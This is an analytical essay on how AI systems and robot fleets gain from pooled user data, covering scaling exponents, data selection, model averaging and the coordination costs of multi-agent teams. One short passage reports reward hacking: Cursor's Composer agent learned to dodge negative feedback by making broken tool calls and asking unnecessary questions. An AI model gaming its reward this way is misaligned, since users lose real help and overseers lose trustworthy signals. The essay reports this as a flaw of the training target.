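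The version Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions, and Cursor reported a 28% higher acceptance rate. If that 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. Programmers then got about as much help as before with fewer interruptions, which is an improvement, but the gain in finished work was much smaller than 28%.

In March 2026 Cursor described applying the same approach to its coding agent, Composer, with billions of tokens from live use. The developer site daily.dev lists the gains for Composer 1.5: users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits, sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and waited 10.3% less for responses.

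Cursor explains that the feedback in this kind of training is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of interactions, preferably from the version of the model being updated. With twice as many users, the batch fills in half the time. This should speed up learning until training and testing, rather than collecting interactions, take up most of the five-hour cycle.

Second, more users make it easier to tell whether a small change is an improvement. If people kept half of the agent's edits before the change, a standard statistical test would need about 30,000 edits from each version to reliably detect a 2.28% increase in that share. Detecting an increase half that size would take four times as many edits.

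However, more feedback can't correct a badly chosen target. Composer learned to avoid negative scores by making broken tool calls, and to put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. Feedback from more users would have reinforced both behaviors.

All of these figures compare one version of a model with another. None compares a model that learned from a million users with one that learned from ten million, so they can't show how the gain varies with the number of users. The search studies come closer, but they vary the number of searches or the amount of stored click data, which would rise in step with the number of users only if new users behaved like the old ones.

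The Google case suggests that a large lead in users may not carry over to general assistants. Google considered using its search clicks in the first stage of training its Gemini models and decided that the benefit wasn't worth the cost. As of 2025, the court found no distinct advantage for the Gemini app over rival chatbots in factual accuracy, despite Google's enormous lead in search. Clicks are a narrow kind of evidence, though, and conversations or completed jobs may teach an assistant more. Rare experience could also matter, since an OpenAI executive testified that slightly more than half of what people want from ChatGPT involves infrequent requests.

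### The last million users

The Bing estimate allows a rough comparison between early and late users. Suppose that everyone makes 100 searches a month and that a ninefold increase in data always adds 1.3 points to the click-through rate. The table shows what another million people's searches do for those who were already there:

| Users before the new million | Extra clicks on the top link per existing user per month | Extra clicks for all existing users per month |
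|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.41 | 410,000 |
| 10 million | 0.056 | 560,000 |
| 100 million | 0.0059 | 590,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.0006 | 590,000 |

When a million people join a search engine with a billion users, each user gains about 1/700 as much as when a million people join an engine with a million users. But all users can benefit from what the engine learns without reducing each other's benefit, and the larger engine has a thousand times as many users, so the total benefit is slightly larger. Robots whose improvement follows a power law do worse, because their total gain shrinks as their remaining errors do.

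The total gain is still modest. At the current rate of 23.5%, the million new users make 23.5 million clicks of their own on top links, about 40 times as many as their data adds for everyone else. The advertising revenue alone would justify adding them, and it would then be worth spending up to about 2.5% of the value of their searches on learning from them.

The comparison can't include the first million, because a logarithm has no finite value at zero. That million is presumably worth far more than any later one, since the engine uses it to learn most of what people commonly ask. The gain per doubling can't stay fixed forever, because the share of searches in which people click the top link can't exceed 100%.

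The calculation also treats all users as alike. A million more people in a city that already has plenty of users mostly repeat known queries. The engine learns more from its first million users in a new language, because they bring many common queries it has hardly seen.

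## What sets the exponent, and whether it can be raised

Ord is pessimistic because he assumes that better training methods reduce the resources needed by a constant factor but leave the exponent unchanged. Theories of where the exponent comes from give some reasons to doubt this, and a few experiments have found curves that change slope.

### A lower curve and a steeper curve

Suppose a new method makes every record worth ten old ones. The reducible loss becomes B·(10D)^(−β), which at β = 0.28 is 52% of what it was. The operator immediately gets the same improvement as from 3.3 more doublings of the fleet. But the method improves only the constant, not the exponent, so the next doubling still removes just 17.6% of the remaining reducible loss. Because less loss remains, the next robot's records save the fleet about half as many errors as before.

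If a method raises β to 0.35 starting from today's loss, the loss does not drop immediately. Each later doubling, however, removes 21.5% of the reducible loss, so halving it takes 2.9 doublings instead of 3.6.

Most of the evidence suggests that better methods improve the constant but not the exponent. Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that better models lowered the error curve with no apparent change in its slope. The three training recipes that Kim and colleagues compared had almost identical exponents.

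Some methods may raise the exponent because their benefit grows with the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses such methods and gives a made-up example, in which a network design cuts the computing needed by a factor of 1.1 on a run of 10^20 arithmetic operations and by a factor of four on a run of 10^25. If the saving grows smoothly in between, it rises as the 0.11th power of computing, which makes the exponent 11% larger over that range. A data method with the same property would modestly raise β, from 0.28 to 0.31, and the gain per doubling, from 17.6% to 19.4%.

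### Filling the gaps between examples

In one theory, the exponent depends on the number of independent ways the data can vary. Sharma and Kaplan proposed this for model size in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020), and Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extended it to the amount of data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021).

If each training example is a point in a space with d dimensions, the learner estimates the answer for a new case from the points around it. When D examples cover the space evenly, the distance between neighbors shrinks as D^(−1/d). Halving that distance takes twice as many examples in one dimension, four times as many in two, and 1,024 times as many in ten.

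A learner that copies the nearest answer makes an error proportional to the gap. One that fits a straight slope between neighbors does better on a smooth problem, with an error proportional to the gap squared. Loss usually grows with the square of the error, so for the better learner it goes as the fourth power of the gap:

R ∝ D^(−4/d), so β = 4/d

A learner that only copies has an exponent of 2/d. In this theory, a better method can double that exponent, but once the learner uses all the available smoothness, the data limits how high it can go.

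An exponent of 0.28 would correspond to about 14 dimensions and one of 0.095 to about 42. These dimensions are calculated from the exponents, so they don't test the theory. Sharma and Kaplan tested it on artificial problems where they could vary the dimension. Bahri and colleagues found that merging image categories into broader ones did not change the exponent, whereas altering the images, for instance by adding noise, affected it strongly.

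A physics problem with few dimensions has a steep curve. Čadež and Kim (2025), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression*, trained networks to estimate three physical quantities of a simulated magnet from a picture of its magnetic pattern. The exponents ranged from 0.8 to 2.3. If the pictures vary in only three important ways, the theory predicts an exponent of 4/3, which is within that range.

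The exponent also tended to rise with the size of the network. For one of the three quantities it rose from 0.8 to 1.8, which would raise the gain per doubling from 43% to 71%. Some of this rise may come from the fitting, since the fits don't include a floor and a small network probably reaches its floor sooner. Bigger models also don't always help. In *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* by Wickrema, Mace and colleagues (2025), error on satellite pictures kept falling as a power law as the data grew from 5,000 images to a million, but models from 86 million to 1.8 billion parameters performed about equally well.

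If the theory is roughly right, a warehouse operator can raise β by making the warehouse more uniform. For example, if fixed lighting and a standard camera height cut the number of dimensions from 16 to 12, β would rise from 0.25 to 0.33, and each doubling would remove 20.6% of the reducible loss instead of 15.9%. But the robots would learn to work only in warehouses like that one.

### A long tail of skills

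Another theory starts from the fact that some lessons come up far more often than others. In *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), Hutter analyzed a learner that only memorizes what it has seen. Michaud, Liu and colleagues developed a similar idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), where a network learns separate skills, starting with those it needs most often.

Let the k-th most common skill come up in a share p_k = c/k^(1+s) of jobs, and suppose the collective masters a skill after seeing it m times. After D jobs it has mastered every skill up to rank n, where D·p_n = m. Solving for n gives

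n = (cD/m)^(1/(1+s))

Jobs that need a rarer skill still fail. Adding up p_k beyond rank n gives a failure share of about (c/s)·n^(−s), which falls as D^(−s/(1+s)). So

β = s/(1+s)

Each skill is either mastered or not, yet the total follows a smooth power law because there are so many rare skills. Take s = 0.4, which gives β = 0.286, and let a skill need ten sightings:

| Pooled jobs | Skills mastered | Jobs that need an unmastered skill | New skills from the next doubling | How often a job needs each new skill, on average |
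|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 61 | 15.5% | 40 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1 million | 1,659 | 4.1% | 1,063 | 1 in 140,000 |
| 100 million | 44,500 | 1.1% | 28,500 | 1 in 14 million |

Each doubling teaches the collective 64% more skills than the one before. But the new skills are only half as useful because they come up less often, so each doubling removes 18% fewer failures than the last.

The exponent β depends on how much the work relies on rare skills. It is 0.5 when s = 1, where common skills cover most jobs, and falls to 0.09 when s = 0.1, where rare skills matter much more. A fleet that does one narrow job probably relies less on rare skills than an assistant that answers anything. This fits the steep curves for robots, although the dimension theory would predict the same.

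Michaud and colleagues tentatively found that the frequencies of skills in a language model's training text roughly matched the model's scaling exponent. This offers some support, but separate skills are hard to identify inside a network. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that a scaling law can summarize results without fully explaining them, and both theories may be partly right.

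### Choosing what to learn from

In the skills example, random experience is also wasteful. After a million jobs, about 96% of the next million need only skills that the collective already has. It might learn faster if it chose which jobs to do.

Suppose a robot needs to find the heaviest box its gripper can lift, somewhere between 0 and 10 kilograms. If it tries random weights, n attempts narrow the range to about 2/n of its original width. If it always tries the middle of the remaining range, ten attempts narrow it to 1/1,024 of the original width. Getting that close with random weights would take about 2,000 attempts. Choosing the midpoint makes error fall exponentially with the number of attempts, faster than any power law.

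Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, showed that choosing from an existing dataset can have a similar effect. In their mathematical model, one simple network learns to reproduce another's yes-or-no answers, and error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. This takes several conditions:

- The original dataset has to be large. With plenty of data the learner should keep the hardest examples, but with little data it should keep the easiest.
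- The share of examples kept has to shrink as the dataset grows.
- The ranking by difficulty has to be accurate. With a flawed ranking, the curve eventually goes back to a power law.

The team also saw signs of faster-than-power-law improvement in image classifiers. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled pictures, most of the ranking methods they tried did poorly, and the best required a lot of computation. A method that needed less computation and no labels let them discard about 20% of the pictures without losing accuracy, which is useful but far short of exponential learning.

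In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 reasoning problems from a pool of about 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on those 1,000 solved 50% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 53% after training on the whole pool and 37% after training on a random 1,000. The competition had only 30 problems, so 50% and 53% differ by a single answer. The model had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, so the chosen problems may have mostly brought out abilities it had before.

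*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) gives conditions under which a small selected dataset beats the full one, even when the selector makes mistakes.

These results, however, measure error against the number of examples *kept*, and a growing collective must also collect the examples it discards. In the skills example, mastering 1,659 skills takes only 16,590 well-chosen records, but the fleet had to do a million jobs to find them. Perfect selection would therefore cut the training set by 98% without reducing the number of robots needed. It would reduce the work of merging but would not change β as a function of fleet size.

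To raise that β, the operator has to change what the robots do. If it could set up practice in whichever skill comes next, ten attempts would be enough to learn each one. The number of skills learned would then grow in proportion to D, and failures would fall as D^(−s). With s = 0.4, doubling D would remove 24% of failures instead of 18%. This only works for skills that the operator knows are missing and can stage, such as handling awkwardly shaped boxes in a test warehouse.

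### An exponent that changes with computing

A single exponent may not describe a whole curve. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models to predict what a robot's cameras will record after a given movement. The models had from 22 million to 8 billion parameters and learned from 6,692 hours of robot activity. The best prediction error for a training budget C followed

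L(C) = E + A·C^(a − b·ln C)

The extra term lets the slope change as C grows. The researchers fitted this curve and a plain power law to models of up to 2 billion parameters, then used both to predict the error of models with 4 and 8 billion. On data from a real robot, the plain power law's predictions were off by about three times as much.

Differentiating the formula gives an effective exponent of 2b·ln C − a. With the fitted values for the real robot, the exponent is about 0.22 at 10^20 operations and 0.43 at 10^22, so the curve gets steeper as the models grow.

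The new formula also has a higher floor, 0.218 instead of 0.182. Doubling the computing removes about 15% of the reducible error at 10^20 operations and about 26% at 10^22. But much less reducible error remains at 10^22, so the cut in total error falls from roughly 4% to roughly 2%. Zholus and colleagues conclude that their models are close to saturation with their current data and training.

The floor depended on the method, and the fitted value fell when the researchers changed the last phase of training so that models practiced predicting further ahead. The new phase used more compute per step and only became worthwhile beyond about 10^21 operations, so a test on small models would have led the researchers to reject it. An operator whose fleet has stopped improving could likewise have reached the limit of its current method while further improvement on the task is still possible.

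The horizontal axis shows the amount of computing, and the researchers drew on the same set of recordings throughout, so these results don't measure the value of adding another robot.

### When more data brings increasing returns

*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) states a common assumption explicitly. In its model, performance always rises with data and the gains eventually shrink, though they might grow before that point.

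Schaefer (2025), in *When Should we Expect Non-Decreasing Returns from Data in Prediction Tasks?*, finds that returns can be non-decreasing when the added data are more facts about each case rather than more cases. In a table with one row per customer, this means adding columns rather than rows.

Schaefer proves that returns to columns increase under these conditions: all the variables follow a joint normal distribution, the correlations between them are independent random draws that average zero, and the firm already has so many rows that it knows every correlation exactly. The average share of the variation that k variables explain is then

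k·v·E[1/(1 − R²)]

where v is the variance of the correlations, R² is the share that k − 1 variables explain, and E[ ] denotes an average. The fraction grows as R² grows, so each variable adds more than the last. With v = 0.01, and replacing R² by its average, ten variables explain about 11% of the variation and the next ten explain another 15 points. Roughly speaking, a new fact also helps the learner separate signal from noise in the facts it already had.

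When the correlations don't average zero, the variables carry some of the same information. In Schaefer's simulations, returns then usually fall at first and rise later. If the correlations are nearly all equal, returns only fall. Increasing returns may also disappear if a firm can collect the most informative facts first, and they have to end once the prediction is perfect. In a test on a million film ratings, Schaefer still found increasing returns after 2,000 films.

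Doubling a fleet of identical robots mostly adds rows of observations, where returns diminish. Fitting every robot with a touch sensor adds columns, or new variables, and so does giving an assistant a longer history with one user. Adding columns can make extra rows more useful, because a thousand variables have almost 500,000 correlations between them, and estimating those well takes many rows. A large collective may therefore gain more from a new sensor than a small collective would.

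### What OpenAI's loss record shows

The sharpest recent break in a learning curve is the sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining progress that Cotra and Denain analyzed for the evaluation group METR. Does this acceleration mean returns to data have improved?

If only the amount of data changed, loss would fall at a rate of

β × R × (growth rate of ln D)

A sevenfold acceleration could come from a higher β, faster growth in data, or a change in something the formula holds fixed, such as a better constant, a bigger model or a lower floor. The record contains only losses and dates, which isn't enough to separate these causes.

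Even the size of R is unknown, and the data growth needed to explain a given fall in loss depends heavily on it. Suppose β is 0.28 and more data accounts for the whole yearly fall of 0.156. The data then had to grow 3.8-fold in a year if the reducible loss started at 0.5, which is plausible, but more than 200-fold if it started at 0.2.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter gw offers a less exotic explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare computing power at once. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact. If gw is right, the break came mostly from better constants and postponed growth, and the pace should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

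The floor for this code must lie below the newest model's loss, so the slow progress from 2022 to 2025 did not mean that models were nearing it. To learn whether β had changed, OpenAI would have to train models with both its 2022 and 2026 recipes, each on several amounts of data. On a log-log plot of loss above the floor against data, parallel lines would mean that only the constant had improved, while a steeper line for 2026 would mean that the exponent had improved.

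The figures also leave out much of what a deployed collective learns. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which is how Cursor, for example, learns from its users. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader capability indexes don't show the break, and METR researchers suggest that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

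### The price of recognizing a useful record

Selection pays only if checking a record costs much less than learning from it. In the skills example, a million jobs contain 16,590 records worth keeping. Measure costs in units of what it takes to merge one record:

| Cost of checking one record | Total cost with selection | Saving compared with merging all million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26,590 | 38-fold |
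| 0.1 | 116,590 | 9-fold |
| 0.5 | 516,590 | 2-fold |

As the pool grows, a smaller share of it is worth keeping, so checking comes to take up most of the total effort. With 100 million jobs and a checking effort of 0.01, checking takes more than two-thirds of the total.

Some of these checks take almost no extra work with robots. A weight sensor can register a dropped box, and when a person takes over the controls, that marks the moment something went wrong. But the most surprising records aren't always the most useful. A smeared camera lens makes ordinary boxes look new, so a selector that favors hard cases will fill the training set with smeared images. In office work, a mistake may not show up until a customer complains months later, and by then finding the record that explains it could take more effort than the lesson justifies.

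Robots that check their own records also can't tell what the others have already found. Suppose 10,000 robots each do 500 jobs a day, and a new kind of box starts turning up in 1% of those jobs. By the end of the first day, the robots have flagged 50,000 records of it, when ten would have been enough. To avoid sending the other 49,990, they would have to update each other during the day.

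## How fast the cost of coordination grows

Becker and Murphy's formula has a single term for coordination, but the cost of merging experience and the cost of working together grow very differently. The merging cost comes from turning everyone's experience into one improved system. Warehouse robots can contribute to that system by sending their records to a central computer, without communicating with each other. Agents that write one program together also have to agree on how to divide the tasks, read each other's work and resolve conflicts. The cost of this joint work can be large even if none of the agents learns anything.

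### Records that go to one place

If every robot sent its records to every other robot, N robots would make N(N − 1) deliveries. That is 999,000 for 1,000 robots and about four times as many for 2,000. With a central learner, as in AgiBot's fleet, each robot uploads its records once and downloads one updated model. The traffic per robot stays the same as the fleet grows, so doubling the fleet only doubles the total.

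The central computer's work also grows with the number of records. As a rule of thumb, training a language model on a token takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter, and generating a token takes about two. Training once on everything an agent writes therefore takes about three times as much computing as generating it, regardless of the number of agents. With γ = 0.095, this pays only if running the agent costs less than about 3% of what its work is worth. In practice, training often takes less than three times the computing resources of generation, because processors handle stored text more efficiently than they generate new text, and the operator can always train on a sample.

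Each copy's share of the training compute stays constant only if the model stays the same size. An operator who enlarges the model about as fast as the data, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, needs four times as much training compute each time the number of copies doubles, so each copy's share doubles. The total then grows as N², as does the number of pairwise messages, though for a different reason. Keeping the model small avoids this, but a small model eventually stops benefiting from more data.

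### Averaging models instead of collecting records

Sometimes the records can't leave the site, for example because they contain a customer's private documents. Each site can then train its own copy of the model, and the operator can average the copies. This usually means sending much more data than sending the records would. An agent that writes a million tokens a day produces a few megabytes of text, while a model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

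Averaging doesn't require every pair of learners to communicate either. In ring averaging, N learners stand in a circle and each cuts its model into N pieces. At every step, each learner passes one piece to its neighbor, which adds its own version of that piece. After N − 1 steps, each learner holds the finished sum for one piece. Another N − 1 steps carry the finished pieces around the ring. Each learner has then sent 2(N − 1) pieces, or

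2(N − 1)/N times the model size

This never reaches twice the model size, however many learners there are. The number of steps does keep growing, though, and each step adds a small delay. For the 20-gigabyte model, suppose each link carries 10 gigabits a second and adds a hundredth of a second per step:

| Learners | Data each one sends | Time spent sending | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 GB | 16 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
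| 8 | 35 GB | 28 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 1,000 | 40 GB | 32 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 10,000 | 40 GB | 32 seconds | 200 seconds |

A branching tree removes most of the delay. With two branches at each point, 10,000 learners form 13 levels below the top, so a piece travels up 13 links and down 13 instead of making 20,000 hops around a ring. No learner sends more data than three times the model size.

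A ring or tree also has to wait for its slowest member. If each learner independently has a 1% chance of being late in a round, a group of eight will all be on time in 92% of rounds, but a group of 100 in only 37%. An operator can leave out the late learners and include their work in the next round.

### What happens when learners rarely synchronize

Learners can also combine their results less often. In standard training, the processors do this after every step. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) studies DiLoCo, a Google method in which several copies of a model each train alone for a number of steps, usually 30 in this study. The system then averages the copies' changes from the last shared model and uses the average to update that model. Every copy starts the next round from the updated model.

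The risk is that the copies drift apart and their changes no longer fit together. To measure this, the researchers trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters using one, two, four or eight copies, and tuned the settings separately for each case. They then trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, using settings predicted from the smaller ones. The table shows the change in total loss compared with standard training:

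| Model size (parameters) | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty is small and mostly shrinks as models get bigger. DiLoCo with two copies did slightly better than standard training, but so did DiLoCo with one copy, because its occasional extra update improves the result. The improvement therefore doesn't mean that splitting up the work helps. At 10 billion parameters, one copy and two copies reached the same loss, 2.086.

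Charles and colleagues summarize the results in a formula in which loss grows as the number of copies raised to the power 0.0116, or about 0.8% per doubling. This increase doesn't reflect the cost of growth alone, because they kept the total amount of text fixed as they added copies.

Doubling the number of copies therefore halved the text each copy saw, but new members of a growing collective bring their own records. Under DeepMind's 2022 scaling law, doubling the text from 48 to 96 billion tokens lowers the total loss of a 2.4-billion-parameter model by about 3%, roughly four times the penalty.

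The formula is less reliable for large groups. At every model size with eight-copy results in the table, the loss rose more from four copies to eight than from two to four. With 2.4 billion parameters, it rose 0.4% from two copies to four and 0.8% from four to eight. A fixed percentage per doubling may therefore underestimate the loss for hundreds of copies. All the copies also trained on random portions of the same web text. Copies that spend a month in different jobs would probably drift further apart, which is the problem Patel raised about merging them.

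Synchronizing less often reduces the communication needed. In a simulation of a model with 10 billion parameters, standard training needed a connection of 105 gigabits a second to keep the processors computing half the time. Synchronizing every 100 steps reduced this to 1.4 gigabits a second. The loss rose somewhat as the copies synchronized less often, but it rose less for larger models.

### Testing and releasing each update

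A merged model still has to pass tests before thousands of robots use it. If one set of tests covers the whole fleet, doubling the fleet halves the testing cost per robot. But better systems need longer tests, because their failures are rarer. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 trials in a row without a failure, and about 600 to be equally confident that it fails less than 0.5% of the time.

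If failures fall as N^(−β), the number of test trials has to grow as N^β. With β = 0.28, doubling the fleet raises the number of trials by 21%, so the number per robot falls by 39%. With an exponent near 1, as in the phone-packing experiment, the number per robot stays about the same. More testing is also needed if new robots do new kinds of work, since an update that improves packing may make folding worse.

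Many operators try an update on a small part of the fleet first, and faults show up sooner in a large fleet. Suppose each robot does 500 jobs a day and an update introduces a fault that appears once in 50,000 jobs. If 1% of a fleet of 1,000 tries the update, the fault appears about once in ten days. If 1% of a fleet of 100,000 tries it, the fault appears about ten times a day.

Installing updates takes up working time, and a poor release schedule can make this overhead grow in proportion to N. Suppose an installation takes five minutes of an eight-hour shift, and the operator releases an update after every 500,000 jobs. A fleet of 1,000 gets one update a day and loses 1% of its working time. A fleet of 10,000 gets ten a day and loses 10%, and a fleet of 100,000 would spend the whole shift installing updates. Releasing one update a day avoids the problem. So does releasing one each time the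 archive grows by, say, 10%, because that takes a large fleet as long as a small one if both have been recording for the same time.

### Agents with a boss and a deadline

*Avalon-M1* reports unusually direct measurements of coordination overhead. The company General Reasoning trained a language model with 120 billion parameters to act as a small organization. One copy is the chief executive and can hire up to eight more copies as specialists. They share files and a message board, work against a deadline and receive the same reward for the group's result.

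The researchers analyzed 12,852 attempts from the last part of training, across 15 software projects and six betting tasks. They counted time spent on messages, reports, hiring and the shared archive as coordination, and excluded idle time.

| Specialists allowed | Share of working time spent on coordination | Left for the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 88.0% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| 8 | 30.4% | 69.6% |

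On six long benchmarks not used in training, coordination took 28% of working time with up to four specialists and 34% with up to eight.

The researchers compared these shares with the two patterns described earlier, a reporting tree and a group where everyone talks to everyone. The tree fitted well, with an R² of 0.88, and each link took about 16% of an agent's time. The all-to-all model had an R² of −0.43, so it predicted worse than guessing the average every time.

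The specialists also dealt with each other, though, so the agents didn't really communicate in a tree. Specialists spent only 1% to 3% of their time dealing with the chief executive, whatever the size of the team. By the end of training, those in the larger teams spent about 12% of their time dealing with each other, compared with 6% in teams of up to two specialists. Each specialist gained about one contact for every three teammates added. In a team of 1,000, that pattern would give every specialist more than 300 contacts, whereas in a tree the average stays below two. Nine agents are too few to show whether overhead levels off.

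If the chief executive is counted as an agent, going from two agents to eight lowered the share of time left for the task from 87.8% to 69.7%. Each doubling reduced the remaining working time by about 11%. If only specialists are counted, the reduction per doubling was 7.5%. Under the break-even rule, a collective would need a γ of at least 0.17 to make up for the 11% reduction.

That comparison is imperfect because these agents were dividing up tasks rather than pooling lessons, and the model they ran on didn't change while they worked. Teams of five to eight specialists did best when they spent 15% to 20% of their time coordinating, and teams that barely coordinated scored below average. These differences were small, and hard problems may cause both low scores and heavy coordination.

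The teams' main advantage was speed. With up to eight specialists, they beat a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, with a mean gain of 3.6 points. With the same token budget as the team, a single agent achieved about four fifths of that gain but took roughly three times as long.

### Why eight specialists don't write eight times as much

The number of lines of code grew as the 0.41st power of the number of specialists. Doubling the specialists produced 33% more code, and eight wrote about 2.4 times as much as one. The exponent was 0.66 in open-ended projects and 0.31 in projects with a fixed specification. The lower exponent makes sense, since a program that has to match an existing library doesn't need eight times as much code when eight agents write it.

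Leaving the chief executive out of the count makes output seem to grow more slowly with team size than it does. The researchers note that their method would give an exponent of about 0.73 even if output were exactly proportional to the size of the whole team. With the chief executive included, going from one specialist to eight takes the team from two agents to nine, a 4.5-fold increase, so a 2.4-fold rise in code corresponds to an exponent of about 0.57.

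Time spent on coordination explains only part of the shortfall, since nine agents still have about 3.6 times as much time left for the task as two do. The rest of the shortfall may come from fixed targets, duplicated work or agents that test and review instead of writing code. Lines of code are also a crude measure of output, because a good engineer sometimes improves a program by deleting them.

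The researchers list further problems with the coordination figures. They counted a whole turn as coordination if the agent read a message in it, but not the next turn, when the agent might act on that message. If work in the shared archive doesn't count as coordination, the average agent's coordination share falls from 21% to 12.5%, and the tree's advantage over the all-to-all model shrinks. The chief executive also decides how many specialists to hire, so harder tasks may lead to both bigger teams and more messages. The figures describe teams of different sizes, but they don't show how adding one agent would change a given team.

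The paper also gives a formula for how quickly a team can finish. Let p be the share of a job that agents can divide, d the extra delay from coordination, and m the number of agents multiplied by the share of their time that goes into useful, non-duplicated work. Compared with a single agent, the team takes

(1 − p) + p/m + d

If p is 90% and d is 5%, even an unlimited number of agents needs 15% of the time one agent would take. *Avalon-M1* takes its method of timing teams from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Every agent has its own clock, and the team's time is the duration of the longest chain of steps in which each had to wait for the one before.

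Limits like this may partly explain why the scores of Anthropic's agent teams rose by less and less as the teams grew from one agent to a hundred. But the same curve would appear if the agents ran out of new ideas, so we can't tell from it how much of the slowdown came from coordination.

### When a team has to share one budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure on six benchmarks, and gave teams and single agents the same total number of tokens.

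On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored 81% higher, because one agent could study company filings while another read the news. On a planning task set in a Minecraft-like game, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. To craft a wall, one agent looked up the recipe, a second checked the inventory and a third did the crafting, although a single agent could do all of it in three short steps.

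The average also includes teams that a sensible operator would not use. If the operator picked the best structure for each benchmark, and a single agent wherever every team did worse, the mean gain would be about 16%. Choosing structures after seeing the results exaggerates this gain, and five sixths of it comes from the financial benchmark.

Agents that worked separately and combined their answers at the end used 58% more resources than a single agent. The increase was 263% for agents that talked as equals, 285% for agents with a central coordinator, and 515% for agents with both. Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent already scored above 45%, since there was less left to gain. These patterns are rough guides, because the study's statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it.

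The fixed budget makes this a stricter test than most growing collectives face, because four agents had to share the computing that one agent would otherwise have used for thinking. A robot operator who buys another robot doesn't take computing away from the existing ones.

Newer models haven't removed the problem. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on building software, at medium and maximum reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons. Raising a single agent's reasoning effort was an alternative worth considering. Evidence on larger teams is thin. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) notes that most studies have looked at either communication or the number of agents, and few have measured how both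 affect performance.

### Thirty agents with one opinion

People pulling on a rope together each pull less hard than they would alone, which psychologists call the Ringelmann effect. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, looked for something similar in agents that answer the same question. They measure a team's effective size, meaning the number of independent answers that would carry as much information as the team's answers do:

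N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is how strongly the agents' answers agree. The formula has the same form as the one that limited the value of extra hours at a single warehouse, but it adds a rule for how agreement changes with team size, ρ = a·N^(−k). If k is 0, agreement doesn't fall as the team grows, and the effective size cannot exceed 1/a. If k is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, roughly as N^k. If k is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to N.

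The researchers fitted this rule to 44 combinations of model, task and type of communication, with teams of up to 30 agents. Most of the models were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When every agent saw all the others' answers and could revise its own, k was about 0 and the effective size leveled off between 1.2 and 1.8. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 debating agents produced no more variety than one.

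Agents that didn't see each other's answers did better on open-ended arithmetic problems, where 30 of them gave about six effective answers. But their mistakes were still so correlated that the number of effectively independent chances of being right stopped growing as more agents were added. Much of the apparent benefit of debate came from answering again. In several tests, agents that saw irrelevant answers to other questions improved about as much as agents that reviewed their own answers.

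Among the configurations tested, only those that mixed different model families avoided the ceiling. This is a problem for a collective whose members all run the same system. But the result applies to agents answering the same question, and it measures repeated answers rather than lost working time. Thirty robots in 30 warehouses can make identical decisions and still move 30 times as many boxes as one robot.

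### Messages that all have to arrive

Agents can learn to coordinate better. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four small language models with no leader or assigned roles. Each agent decided when to send and read messages, and the whole team received one reward. The researchers then tested teams of up to 16 without further training.

In one task, each agent got a private number and one agent had to submit the complete sorted list. With eight agents, the trained teams solved over 25 times as many problems as the strongest alternative. Even if the trained teams solved every problem, the alternative solved fewer than 4%, so the absolute gain may be less impressive than the ratio. In the other task, agents searched a branching maze for an exit. Communication cut repeated exploration by nearly half, and the success rate was up to 9.4 percentage points higher than when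 the same number of agents searched alone.

The list task gets much harder as the team grows. If each message gets through and is correctly recorded with probability q, a particular agent receives everybody's number with probability

q^(N − 1)

With q = 99%, this is 97% for four agents, 86% for 16, 37% for 100 and about one in 23,000 for 1,000. If every agent broadcasts one number, the team makes N(N − 1) deliveries, and each agent has to read N − 1 messages.

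Pooled experience tolerates failures much better. If 1% of a fleet's records never reach the central computer, the fleet has 1% less data. With β = 0.28, this raises its reducible loss by 0.28%, regardless of the fleet's size.

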